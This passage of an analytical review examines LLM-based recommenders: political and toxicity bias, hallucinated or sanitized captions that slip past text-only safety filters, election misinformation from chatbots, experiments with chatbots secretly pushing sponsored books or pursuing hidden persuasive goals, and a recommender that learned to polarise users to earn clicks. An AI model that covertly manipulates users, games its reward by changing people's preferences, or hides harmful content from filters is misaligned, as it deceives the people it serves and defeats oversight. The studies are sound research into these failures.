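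Toxicity depended much more on the prompt. When asked for posts that would get likes and comments, Claude and Gemini picked clearly more toxic posts than the pool, and GPT-4o Mini picked slightly more toxic ones. When asked for informative posts, all three avoided toxic ones, so an operator can apparently reduce this bias by changing a sentence in the prompt.

### Left-leaning authors

On X, the models favoured left-leaning authors. These authors wrote 17.9 per cent of the posts in the pool, and their share of the chosen posts was about 9 percentage points higher, which would put it at about 27 per cent. Right-leaning authors wrote 43.4 per cent of the pool, and their share fell by about 4 points, which would put it at about 39 per cent. On these figures, the gap between the two groups narrowed but did not reverse, although Pagan and colleagues write that the political make-up of the pool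 was inverted.

The effect varied with the prompt. The left's share rose by almost 17 points when the models looked for posts that would start a debate, but hardly changed when they looked for posts that would go viral. When they looked for posts that would get likes and comments, right-leaning authors were slightly overrepresented relative to the pool. Differences by gender were smaller and inconsistent. Claude picked a smaller share of women than the pool contained, while the other two models picked a slightly larger share.

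The researchers trained a separate model to predict which posts the LLMs would pick, and measured how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Polarisation contributed most, followed by topic and toxicity. The author's politics, gender and minority status contributed almost nothing, partly because the LLMs had no information about authors beyond what the posts revealed. The result still helps explain the advantage of left-leaning authors, who presumably wrote more of the kinds of post the LLMs tended to pick. Hiding authors' names wouldn't remove such a bias, because they were already hidden in this experiment.

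The political result is based on only 279 authors from X, so a few prolific ones could have a large influence on it. The researchers used two small LLMs to guess each author's politics from a profile and a sample of posts. They counted an author as unknown if the LLMs' answers differed or were inconclusive, and these authors wrote more than a third of the posts.

The figures also don't describe a working feed, because real systems use the reader's history and each post's popularity, either of which could weaken or strengthen these preferences. The researchers tested the model versions current in December 2025 and January 2026, and later ones may choose differently. They also didn't compare the models with a conventional recommender. Ranking by clicks and replies may favour polarised posts at least as much, so the results can't show whether replacing such a system with an LLM would make a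 feed better or worse.

### What researchers have hardly studied

The fairness survey by Ma and colleagues, from June 2026, draws on 77 papers. Counting the entries in each square of its grid of causes and people affected gives:

| Source of bias | Users | Items and providers | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social attributes | 13 | "Rarely studied explicitly" | 2 |
| Language and knowledge from pretraining | 4 | 3 | 1 |
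| Data about past behaviour | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Design of the system | 2 | 11 | 3 |

The largest group, which includes FaiRLLM and CFaiRLLM, examines whether users get different recommendations when a request mentions gender, race or another attribute. The next largest examines how design choices, such as prompt wording, affect which items people see. Out-of-domain bias fits best in the second row, which has only eight entries, only one of which covers users and providers together.

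A study of that kind is difficult because it has to measure what both sides gain or lose and separate what the model learned in pretraining from ordinary popularity. Suppose an LLM recommends a famous steakhouse to Emily and leaves out a good Ethiopian restaurant. It may have associated her name with steak, or the steakhouse may have appeared more often in its training text. Either would harm the Ethiopian restaurant, but only the first depends on who is asking. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by repeating the request with many names, but would still need to know how much Emily would have enjoyed the Ethiopian restaurant and how much business it lost.

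The rows are also harder to separate than the grid suggests. Ma and colleagues meant to give each study one main square, but three studies appear in two rows. One, by Shen and colleagues, is listed under both pretraining and past behaviour, which is reasonable because their system had learned from both. Pagan and colleagues' study is listed under system design, although they attribute the biases they found to what the models learned in training. A classification by cause works only if researchers can identify the cause, and with a finished commercial model they usually can't. FaiRLLM rules out the recommender's own records as a cause, but it can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

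Results from different studies are also hard to compare. If one model has an SNSR of 0.17 and another has 0.10, the difference may come from the prompts, list lengths or definitions of the groups. Many studies report a single run, even though an LLM can give different lists in response to the same request. Without repeated runs, a reader can't tell whether a small gap between groups is larger than the gap between lists from two identical requests.

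Most of the evidence is in English, and most tests consist of one request and one answer. Hardly any follow a conversation, in which a first recommendation based on a stereotype could affect everything after it. If Keisha accepts a cheap restaurant because the app offered nothing else, the app records that she likes cheap restaurants. An auditor who checks later recommendations only against her history will find that they fit it.

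## What goes wrong when the system writes the content it recommends?

When a generative recommender writes about items or creates them, the content itself can be wrong. This problem is distinct from bias, since a biased list of restaurants can still contain only real ones, accurately described.

Suppose Daniel, who uses a wheelchair, asks a travel site for a Lisbon hotel with a step-free entrance. A conventional recommender might show him an unsuitable hotel. One that uses an LLM can make three further mistakes:

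- It can invent an item, by recommending a hotel that doesn't exist.
- It can misdescribe a real one, by promising a step-free entrance when the listing doesn't mention the entrance at all.
- It can hide a fault. Guests have complained about six steps at the door, and the site's summary of their reviews praises the "historic doorway".

A hotel owner can mislead Daniel on a conventional site too, with a false or flattering listing, but the site can trace the words to the owner and demand a correction. If an LLM wrote the summary, the owner may never have seen it.

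### Requests and pushed content

The most detailed taxonomy of such errors comes from Pinterest, a site where people search for and save pictures. Herlihy and colleagues presented it at a workshop in August 2025 and released it as a preprint in September 2026. It covers recommenders that don't converse with their users. In these systems the LLM often works in the background, for example by rewording a search or captioning a picture, and users may see only the resulting items.

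The taxonomy divides the system's work by who starts it. In "pull" tasks, a user makes a request, and the system interprets it, finds matching items and ranks them. In "push" tasks, the operator starts the work, and the system labels new pictures, summarises items, promotes some of them and learns from records of past behaviour.

Daniel's search is a pull task. If the site's LLM has already written a short description of every hotel in Lisbon, writing those descriptions was a push task that affects what his search finds. If a description leaves out a hotel's ramp, that hotel may never appear in his results, and he couldn't tell from the search why it was missing.

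### True, observed and inferred attributes

For pull tasks, Herlihy and colleagues define harms by comparing three values of a sensitive attribute, such as gender or disability. For a given user and attribute:

- A is the true value.
- Ā is the value the system has observed. It equals A if the user has revealed the attribute, and * (unknown) otherwise.
- Â is the value the system acts on. It may match what the user revealed, it may be wrong, or it may be * because the system ignored what the user revealed.

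Daniel typed "wheelchair", so for disability Ā = A. He didn't give his age, so for age Ā = *. The harms are then:

| Harm | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory output | h(y given A) = 1 | The system suggests "outfits for chubby women" |
| Erasure or reification | Â ≠ A | "Bi pride outfit ideas" leads to shirts with the gay pride flag |
| Quality-of-service harm | Â = *, although Ā ≠ * | "Makeup for darker skintones" leads to products chosen without regard to skin tone |

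In the first row, y is the system's output, and h is a detector that returns 1 if the output is offensive about people with the user's attributes. The definition depends on the detector's accuracy, and Herlihy and colleagues list accurate detectors among the things researchers still need to build.

The notation gives the same condition for two different harms, erasure and reification. Erasure makes an identity disappear, as the flag does for bisexual users. Reification treats a social category as a plain fact about a person, as when GPT-4o assumed that a 25-year-old stock trader was a man.

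Its main use is to show that a system can do harm by ignoring an attribute as well as by guessing one. If an operator forbids the model to use any sensitive attribute, the model will make fewer bad guesses about gender, but it will also recommend hotels with steps to Daniel.

The condition Â ≠ A also misses some unfounded guesses. If a model assumes that every stock trader is a man, the guess is equally unfounded for all of them, but the condition holds only for those who aren't men. Read literally, it also covers a system that leaves Daniel's age unknown, which is usually what the system ought to do, though it is presumably meant to cover only wrong values, not missing ones.

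Other examples come from a task in which a model expands a user's search into three related ones. For "food for short men", GPT-4 Turbo generated "best diet for increasing height". For "diet tips for fat women", Meta's Llama 3 generated searches about women over 40 and women with polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder. A recommender that uses these searches will return items meant for other people, even if the user never sees the searches.

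Some of the evidence can be read in other ways. Herlihy and colleagues think GPT-4o guessed the politics of a 55-year-old male farmer from Oklahoma when it recommended ten autobiographies, but the list includes both Ronald Reagan's and that of Jane Fonda, who is famous for protesting against the Vietnam War. Most of the paper's examples come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They illustrate what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does, and newer models may behave differently.

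### When the text doesn't fit the item

Push tasks can go wrong in another way, which Herlihy and colleagues call semantic misalignment. A model that writes a caption has to reconcile the picture, the operator's instructions and the habits it acquired in training. If these conflict, the caption may follow the instructions and habits at the expense of the picture. There are three kinds:

- **Sanitization:** the text makes harmful or borderline material sound pleasant.
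- **Hallucination:** the text contains a claim that the item doesn't support, or that contradicts known facts.
- **Superfluous or disingenuous pro-social additions:** the text dwells approvingly on a group's identity when this isn't the point of the picture.

A hallucination can make an item sound better or worse than it is, while sanitization always makes it sound better. Sanitization can do this without stating anything false, so fact-checking may not catch it.

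When Herlihy and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a caption with a positive tone for a photograph of used syringes, it wrote an appeal for a cleaner planet and did not mention the syringes. If a safety filter checked only the caption, because text takes less compute to process than images, it would detect nothing harmful. The recommender would then use the same caption to choose an audience, and might show the picture to a child who likes posts about recycling.

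The filter judged the caption correctly, but the problem is how the caption differs from the photograph, which the filter never received. If GPT-4o gave the same caption to a picture of children planting trees, any filter that reads only captions would have to treat the two pictures alike. Improving the filter's judgement of text can't solve this, because the caption leaves out the information that distinguishes the pictures.

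It isn't obvious that a site should block the photograph, since a clean-up campaign might use it. Herlihy and colleagues also worry about posts that promote self-harm, eating disorders or disinformation. In another of their examples, GPT-4o's plain caption described a person as "thoughtful or stressed", while its positive caption described them as "taking a moment to breathe and reflect". Losing the word "stressed" could matter a lot if the picture accompanied a post about self-harm.

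Two other examples suggest that the categories are harder to separate in practice. For a picture of a forest fire, the positive caption praised firefighters and communities for coming together, while the plain caption mentioned only flames, trees and the night sky. If there were no firefighters in the picture, the praise for them was hallucination as well as sanitization. Neither caption for a wartime poster mentioned its words, "Colored man is no slacker", so removing the request for a positive tone wouldn't have been enough to fix the omission.

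The example of pro-social additions comes from alt-text, the descriptions that software reads aloud to people who can't see an image. GPT-4o described six women as having "diverse skin tones and hairstyles, contributing to the image's vibrancy". It described seven women in a second picture as elegantly dressed and didn't mention their skin. Herlihy and colleagues argue that this can single out some groups as unusual. But the prompt asked for people's physical appearance, and a blind user may want to know it. Mentioning skin tone in both descriptions, without the compliment, would answer the objection and keep the information.

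A request that no real item satisfies can also lead to hallucination. If Daniel wants a step-free hotel with a piano for under €80 and none exists, an LLM might invent one or drop a condition without telling him. Herlihy and colleagues think this is especially likely when a sensitive attribute narrows the choice. They would tolerate some harmless invention, such as a fanciful account of who might enjoy an item, but not invented claims about a product's safety or its suitability for vulnerable people.

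### Who is responsible for the caption?

Nobody, in the ordinary sense, wrote the caption about a cleaner planet. The photographer uploaded an accurate picture, an employee asked for a pleasant tone, OpenAI had trained its model to follow instructions, and the filter's developers had built a tool that judged text correctly. Deldjoo and colleagues observe that generative recommenders blur the line between curating content and creating it, which makes authorship and responsibility unclear, but they don't resolve the problem.

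The MIT repository's causal taxonomy doesn't settle it either. It classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system caused them, and here the employee's instruction and the model's tendencies were both necessary. The best answer is probably "other", which is no help in deciding what to fix.

Asking who could have prevented the error is more useful. The operator chose to use generated captions, controlled the prompt, and had both the picture and the caption, so it could have compared them. It couldn't have inspected the model's training. OpenAI could have changed the training, but couldn't have known that a filter would rely on the captions. Most of the practical responsibility therefore falls on the operator, at least for errors that a comparison would reveal.

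Operators may find that responsibility hard to exercise. Changing a conventional recommender usually takes engineers, whereas anyone on the staff can add a sentence to a prompt. An employee who adds the word "uplifting" could alter every new caption within a day, without anyone thinking of it as a change to the safety system. Herlihy and colleagues see this wider access as more democratic, but they warn that gaps between what people intended and what they got may become harder to detect. Teams are moving from large-scale measurement to reading smaller samples of text, often with the help of another LLM, which has its own biases.

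### False statements presented as facts

Deldjoo and colleagues define misinformation as false information that people spread unintentionally, and disinformation as false information that people spread on purpose. A conventional recommender can spread either, but only after someone else has created it. A generative recommender can also produce misinformation itself when its training data is faulty or it wrongly infers what the user wants.

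How often models do this depends partly on whether they guess. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions on many topics and calculates:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions the model declined to answer)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November 2026, when GPT-6.2 Astra didn't give the right answer, it guessed 59 per cent of the time and declined the rest. The rate for GPT-6.2 Sol was 55 per cent. These are percentages of the questions each model didn't answer correctly, not of all its answers.

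The October figures, in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), help to show the difference. The rate was 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm's overall score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so the rates and scores together imply roughly these results:

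| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% |

Claude gave the most right and the most wrong answers. That might be acceptable for film trivia, but Daniel would be better off with "I don't know" than with a wrong guess about the entrance. The rates don't measure how often a travel site would invent hotels, especially one whose model looks them up in a catalogue.

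Newer models don't always guess less. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate had fallen from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is higher than GPT-6 Astra's.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 allowed a test closer to recommendation, because a voter guide lists options and describes them. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes how The Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of them. ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri, and Claude misdescribed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Many errors came from websites that the chatbots cited, which also seemed to contain AI-written text.

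Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers seven chatbots and AI search tools. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated for one voting question in three, Copilot's for one in four and ChatGPT's for one in ten. The services failed to answer 32 per cent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English. Spanish speakers therefore got a worse service, although a failure to answer doesn't misinform anyone.

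McQue (2026) covered the study for the US public radio network NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. NPR also ran its own test of five chatbots. According to a summary of that report, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), four of the five listed candidates to vote for when pushed, and OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a study that found nearly a third of answers incomplete or outdated, but an incomplete answer isn't necessarily false.

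Whether chatbots leave people worse informed depends on what they would have used instead. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with an ordinary search engine. The UK AI Security Institute found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as those who used a search engine. This is good evidence against the broad fear that chatbots make voters ignorant. It is weaker evidence about practical details, because someone can learn a great deal about housing policy from a chatbot and still miss the registration deadline because the chatbot gave the wrong date.

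### Remedies and their weak points

The most direct remedy for sanitization is to check each caption against its picture. This takes more work, and avoiding that work was one reason to use captions. An operator could check only a sample to estimate how common the problem is, but this would miss most individual cases.

Herlihy and colleagues propose screening items before the model describes them, so that unsuitable ones never get a cheerful caption. Where this isn't feasible, the operator can prompt the model to check whether the task makes sense for the item, and to decline or express uncertainty if it doesn't. That relies on the model to detect the syringes it previously left out, which might work, since GPT-4o described them accurately when it wasn't prompted for a positive tone. Another option is to fall back on an older, non-generative system, but the operator still needs a way to know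 when to switch.

For pull tasks, they suggest studying search records to learn which sensitive terms people add on purpose, such as "plus-size" or "for elderly", and passing those terms to the rest of the system. Terms the model adds without support from the user deserve more suspicion. An operator can filter them out or train the model not to produce them. But filters make more mistakes about groups that were rare in their training data, so they may work worst for some of the people they are meant to protect.

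Instructions take fewer resources than retraining, but they can interfere with each other. Herlihy and colleagues advise operators to define contested words such as "race" and "discrimination" in the prompt and to add examples, though they did not test these measures. They also note that LLMs follow long prompts less reliably, and that when instructions conflict, it is hard to predict which one the model will ignore. Too many prohibitions can themselves cause sanitization.

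Having a model look things up does not always prevent false statements. Schaul and Duncan found that chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic still made significant errors, even though both companies had partnerships to supply them with trusted election information. A travel site has an easier task, because it can restrict the model to its own listings and have it quote what the hotel said about the entrance. If the hotel said nothing, the site should tell Daniel so, and someone there will have to phone the hotel and ask about the steps.

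## Does a system that talks manipulate people more than one that ranks?

A recommender that talks can influence people's choices much more than one that only ranks, but talking alone doesn't have this effect. In the most direct comparison so far, people chose sponsored books about as often with a neutral chatbot as with an ordinary search page. The rate more than doubled when the chatbot had instructions to promote those books.

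Outsiders can also manipulate the system itself, as when a publisher pays for fake reviews to push its novel up the rankings. This needs a different remedy from manipulation by the system. A bookshop can stop its own chatbot from pushing certain titles, but it has to detect a publisher's fake reviews.

### What counts as manipulation?

In their 2024 book, Deldjoo and colleagues distinguish nudges, manipulation and exploitation. Nudges are easy to resist and fit the user's preferences, manipulation is harder to resist, and exploitation goes against those preferences. If the bookshop's chatbot talks Ana into buying a celebrity memoir by finding fault with every alternative, it may be manipulating her even if she loves the memoir.

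A very good argument is also hard to resist, so *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates manipulation from rational persuasion by how the influence works. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, and lets them think it over. Manipulation gets around their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. On this view, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it doesn't respect their autonomy. Akbulut and colleagues call this "process harm". If the manipulation succeeds and leaves the person worse off, it also causes "outcome harm".

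### The sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and methods recorded in advance. The 2,012 participants, all regular ebook readers in the United States, each chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to treat as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the others.

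About 400 people took part in each of five conditions:

- **Search placement:** an ordinary search page put sponsored books at the top of each page of results.
- **Chat placement:** an LLM talked to the participant and showed books in a row, with sponsored ones first. It used their original, neutral descriptions.
- **Chat persuasion:** the page looked the same, but the LLM had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
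- **Persuasion with labels:** the researchers also warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books, and marked those books "Sponsored".
- **Concealed persuasion:** the LLM had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

The chat conditions used five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. The researchers found no significant differences between them.

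| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Random choice would have given about 20 per cent, and the result for search placement isn't clearly above that. The paper's main finding, that persuasion nearly tripled the rate, is therefore a comparison with advertising that barely worked.

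The researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the named books that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Under chat persuasion, 22.3 per cent of people noticed bias, and about 80 per cent of the books they named were sponsored, which gives an average score of 0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179. The average is low mainly because more than three-quarters of people noticed no bias. Concealing the persuasion reduced the share who noticed bias to 14.6 per cent, but it also made the chatbot less persuasive.

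The rate was 5.7 points lower with labels and a warning, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers planned for enough participants to detect a difference of about 10 points, so they could have missed a smaller effect. They also tested the labels in the second experiment, two weeks after the first, on newly recruited people. Still, more than half of those who knew that the chatbot was promoting certain books chose one of them. Salvi and colleagues suggest that a label identifies the sponsored book without helping people recognise the chatbot's arguments as a sales pitch.

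### How the chatbots sold books

The persuasive chatbots praised sponsored books lavishly and often linked them to what the person had said about their tastes. But the techniques most closely associated with success were adding warnings and caveats about the other books and describing them briefly and flatly. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

For Ana, this might mean two warm paragraphs about the memoir, followed by a remark that *Lord Jim* is a classic but some readers find it slow. Every sentence could be true, so an auditor who checks each one for accuracy would miss the bias, which lies in the difference between the two descriptions. The models rarely made things up, though they did so slightly more often for sponsored books. Because the models chose their techniques during each conversation, the link between caveats and sales is a correlation. Some customers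 may have both invited more caveats and been easier to persuade.

After choosing a book, people could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30.3 and 38.7 per cent kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions, so more than 60 per cent in every condition preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had produced "genuine conviction", but the result is better evidence that people didn't care much about their choices, however they had made them. It does suggest that people who were persuaded didn't value their books much less than other people did.

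The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. In the persuasion conditions, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it the first time. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels, so they apparently learned something from the debriefing that they hadn't learned from the labels.

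By the definitions in the 2024 book, this looks like manipulation, because most people didn't notice the influence and a warning did little to help them resist it. It is less clearly exploitation, because the sponsored books were selected at random and people valued them about as much as the books that others had chosen more freely.

### The chat format or the words?

Moving from search placement to chat placement added 4.4 points, which could be chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4, so most of the increase came from the persuasive text rather than the chat format.

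This doesn't quite settle whether conversation matters, because no group saw persuasive text on an ordinary search page. A bookshop could test this by having an LLM write a glowing description of the memoir and a dull one of *Lord Jim*, then showing both in a ranked list. Conversation would add nothing if the list worked as well as the chatbot, but if the list worked less well, part of the chatbot's power would come from asking Ana what she likes and answering her objections.

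The experiments also show what a chatbot can do when told to sell, not what shopping assistants usually do. Participants chose one free ebook in one sitting, and people spending their own money on a laptop or choosing a pension may be harder to persuade. Repeated use could make people more trusting or more suspicious. But a real advertiser would promote books to people likely to want them, which could work better than promoting them at random.

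### Political conversations

Experiments on political opinion provide better evidence about conversation itself. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants talked to one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues, except for some who instead read a 200-word message written by an LLM. On a 100-point scale of agreement, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41 per cent) further than its written message did. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points (52 per cent). Between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

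Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, much longer than it takes to read 200 words, so some of their advantage may come from the amount of argument rather than the back-and-forth. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a smaller body of evidence, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

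Chatbots can also outperform political advertising. For *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Kalla and Le ran two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the first, support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower university fees that states charge their residents rose by 20.3 points after a conversation with a chatbot and by 13.5 points after a campaign video. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive in the study and xAI's Grok the least. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for a candidate in American, Canadian and Polish elections had larger effects than video adverts usually do.

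These comparisons favour the chatbot in one respect, because the experimenters supplied the audience. A campaign video in Chen and colleagues' experiment lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words. Outside a paid survey, far fewer people will debate a chatbot about university fees than will sit through a short advert. Participants in Lin and colleagues' study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so it is unclear how well the results apply to real campaigns.

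None of these experiments included a ranked feed. A feed might influence someone through thousands of small selections over a year, so an experiment with nine-minute chatbot conversations can't show whether feeds or chatbots have the larger effect in the long run.

### Facts, true and false

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested eight ways of arguing, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. The most effective was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which was 27 per cent more persuasive than an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. This doesn't hold for every model. Chen and colleagues found that the instruction to supply facts and evidence made GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive.

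Many of the claims used in fact-based persuasion were wrong, so it was less rational than it sounds. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and only 62 per cent were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. A typical fact-heavy conversation therefore contained about ten inaccurate claims.

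The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the source of the persuasion. Telling another model to use invented information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Still, the person talking to the model can't easily tell the ten bad claims from the fifteen good ones. A single conversation can therefore mix rational persuasion with misrepresentation, and an evaluator who has to put the whole conversation in one category will miss part of what happened.

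### Is personalised text "far more persuasive"?

Deldjoo and colleagues write in their 2024 book that content written for one person "can be far more persuasive than generic recommendations". They cite *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz and colleagues, 2024). In one of that paper's studies, people rated political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology. They also said they would give more money to the politician, but the effect was small. A person one standard deviation more liberal than another offered about $2 more out of $100 to a politician who used liberal messages instead of conservative ones.

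That study compared messages that matched people's views with messages that didn't, a comparison that can make personalisation look more effective than it is. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) also tested generic messages, in two studies of donation appeals. Messages written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, while correctly personalised messages did better than generic ones in only one. Part of the gap between matched and mismatched messages may therefore exist because a mismatch makes a message less persuasive.

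The best evidence for personalisation comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They arranged 600 short debates in which 900 people argued with either GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers then compared the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent, using debates between two people without personal information as the baseline:

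| Opponent | Change in odds of greater agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% (not significant) |
| Person with personal information | −15.7% (not significant) |

The 81.2 per cent compares personalised GPT-4 with human debaters, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 had without personal information. The effect of personalisation alone is the ratio of the first two rows, 1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.49, which means personal information raised GPT-4's odds by about 49 per cent. That is still a large effect, but the evidence for it is only moderately strong (P = 0.04).

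*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) wrongly cites the larger number, 81.2 per cent, as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and describes a "consensus" that personalisation is decisive. Its experiment personalised the text in every condition that used an AI model, so it couldn't test that claim.

There is no consensus that personalisation makes models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's initial opinions and the reasons for them. In some versions, they also trained the models on up to nine further details, such as age and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than 1 point. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) report in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that tailoring messages to demographic details didn't help in an earlier study, although they think better models or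 methods might find an effect. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit either.

Personalisation can appear to work when it doesn't. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), Lin and colleagues first ran three experiments in which every chatbot had information about the participant's preferences. When they analysed the conversations afterwards, personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. They then ran a fourth experiment that included chatbots without this information, and found no significant difference between the two kinds of chatbot.

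In their own experiment, Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people to decide whether an imaginary city should follow its experts' advice on a budget for flood barriers, and then had an assistant argue against the experts. Some people got explanations with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies, but the plain, neutral version was the most persuasive. The tailoring was rather clumsy, since the assistant announced that it was using the person's background, and subtler versions might do better. Still, the assistant didn't need personalisation to be persuasive. In every condition, most people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

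On this evidence, the book's claim is too strong. Personalised text is sometimes more persuasive than generic text, but the largest experiment found a very small average effect. The claim might still be true of personalisation that these experiments didn't test. They gave models a few facts about a stranger, whereas a bookshop might have ten years of Ana's purchases. A recommender can also personalise the choice of book as well as the argument for it, and finding a book Ana wants is a different task from persuading her to buy one she doesn't want.

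### Manipulation that nobody requested

The book-selling chatbots had both a goal and permission to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues tested what happens when an operator supplies only the goal. Their experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the hidden goal without those instructions and told it not to deceive people.

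They found that the model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict how often it succeeded. Counting such techniques in a bookshop's chat records would therefore be a poor way to estimate how many customers changed their minds. Results also differed between topics and countries, so an experiment on American ebook readers may not apply to medical advice in India.

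A system can also learn to manipulate people when its operator hasn't given it a persuasive goal. The usual cause is reward misspecification, such as rewarding clicks when the aim is to inform readers. This is most worrying with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. If changing the user makes later rewards easier to get, the software may learn to change the user.

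### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe this danger for systems that only select items. A recommendation can lead to a reward in two ways:

1. The user likes the article and clicks on it.
2. The article changes the user's interests, and the user then clicks on more of the later articles.

The operator wants the system to match its recommendations to users' preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when the system learns to change those preferences through its recommendations. They test for this by asking whether the system ever makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations couldn't change anyone's preferences.

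In one simulation, a recommender chose 30 articles in a row from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. One simulated user, on the "strong left", clicked on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. Seeing articles from the opposing side made such users more partisan, and therefore more likely to click on articles from their own side.

Tampering with the user can increase a recommender's total clicks. Showing this user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 clicks on average. If it also raises the probability of a click on every later left-wing article by 0.03, the recommender recovers the loss after ten of these articles (10 × 0.03 = 0.3) and gains from every one after that. Annoying the user therefore increases total clicks early in the sequence but not near the end.

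The recommender learned a strategy much like this. In roughly the first quarter of the sequence, it identified whether the user was left-wing or right-wing. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the other side, which made the user more partisan. In the second half, it showed the user what they wanted. It used the same strategy on simulated users it wasn't trained on, but not on centrists, because it had no way to polarise them in this simulation.

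A much cruder method earned similar rewards by recommending articles at random for a while and then sticking with the most successful source. Tampering was therefore hardly necessary, yet the software learned it each time the researchers repeated the training. An operator who looked only at total clicks might not notice a difference between the two methods.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, citing research on social media, and then showed that an algorithm could find and exploit it. The simulation therefore doesn't show that real feeds polarise people this way. Real people also change their minds for reasons unrelated to their feeds.

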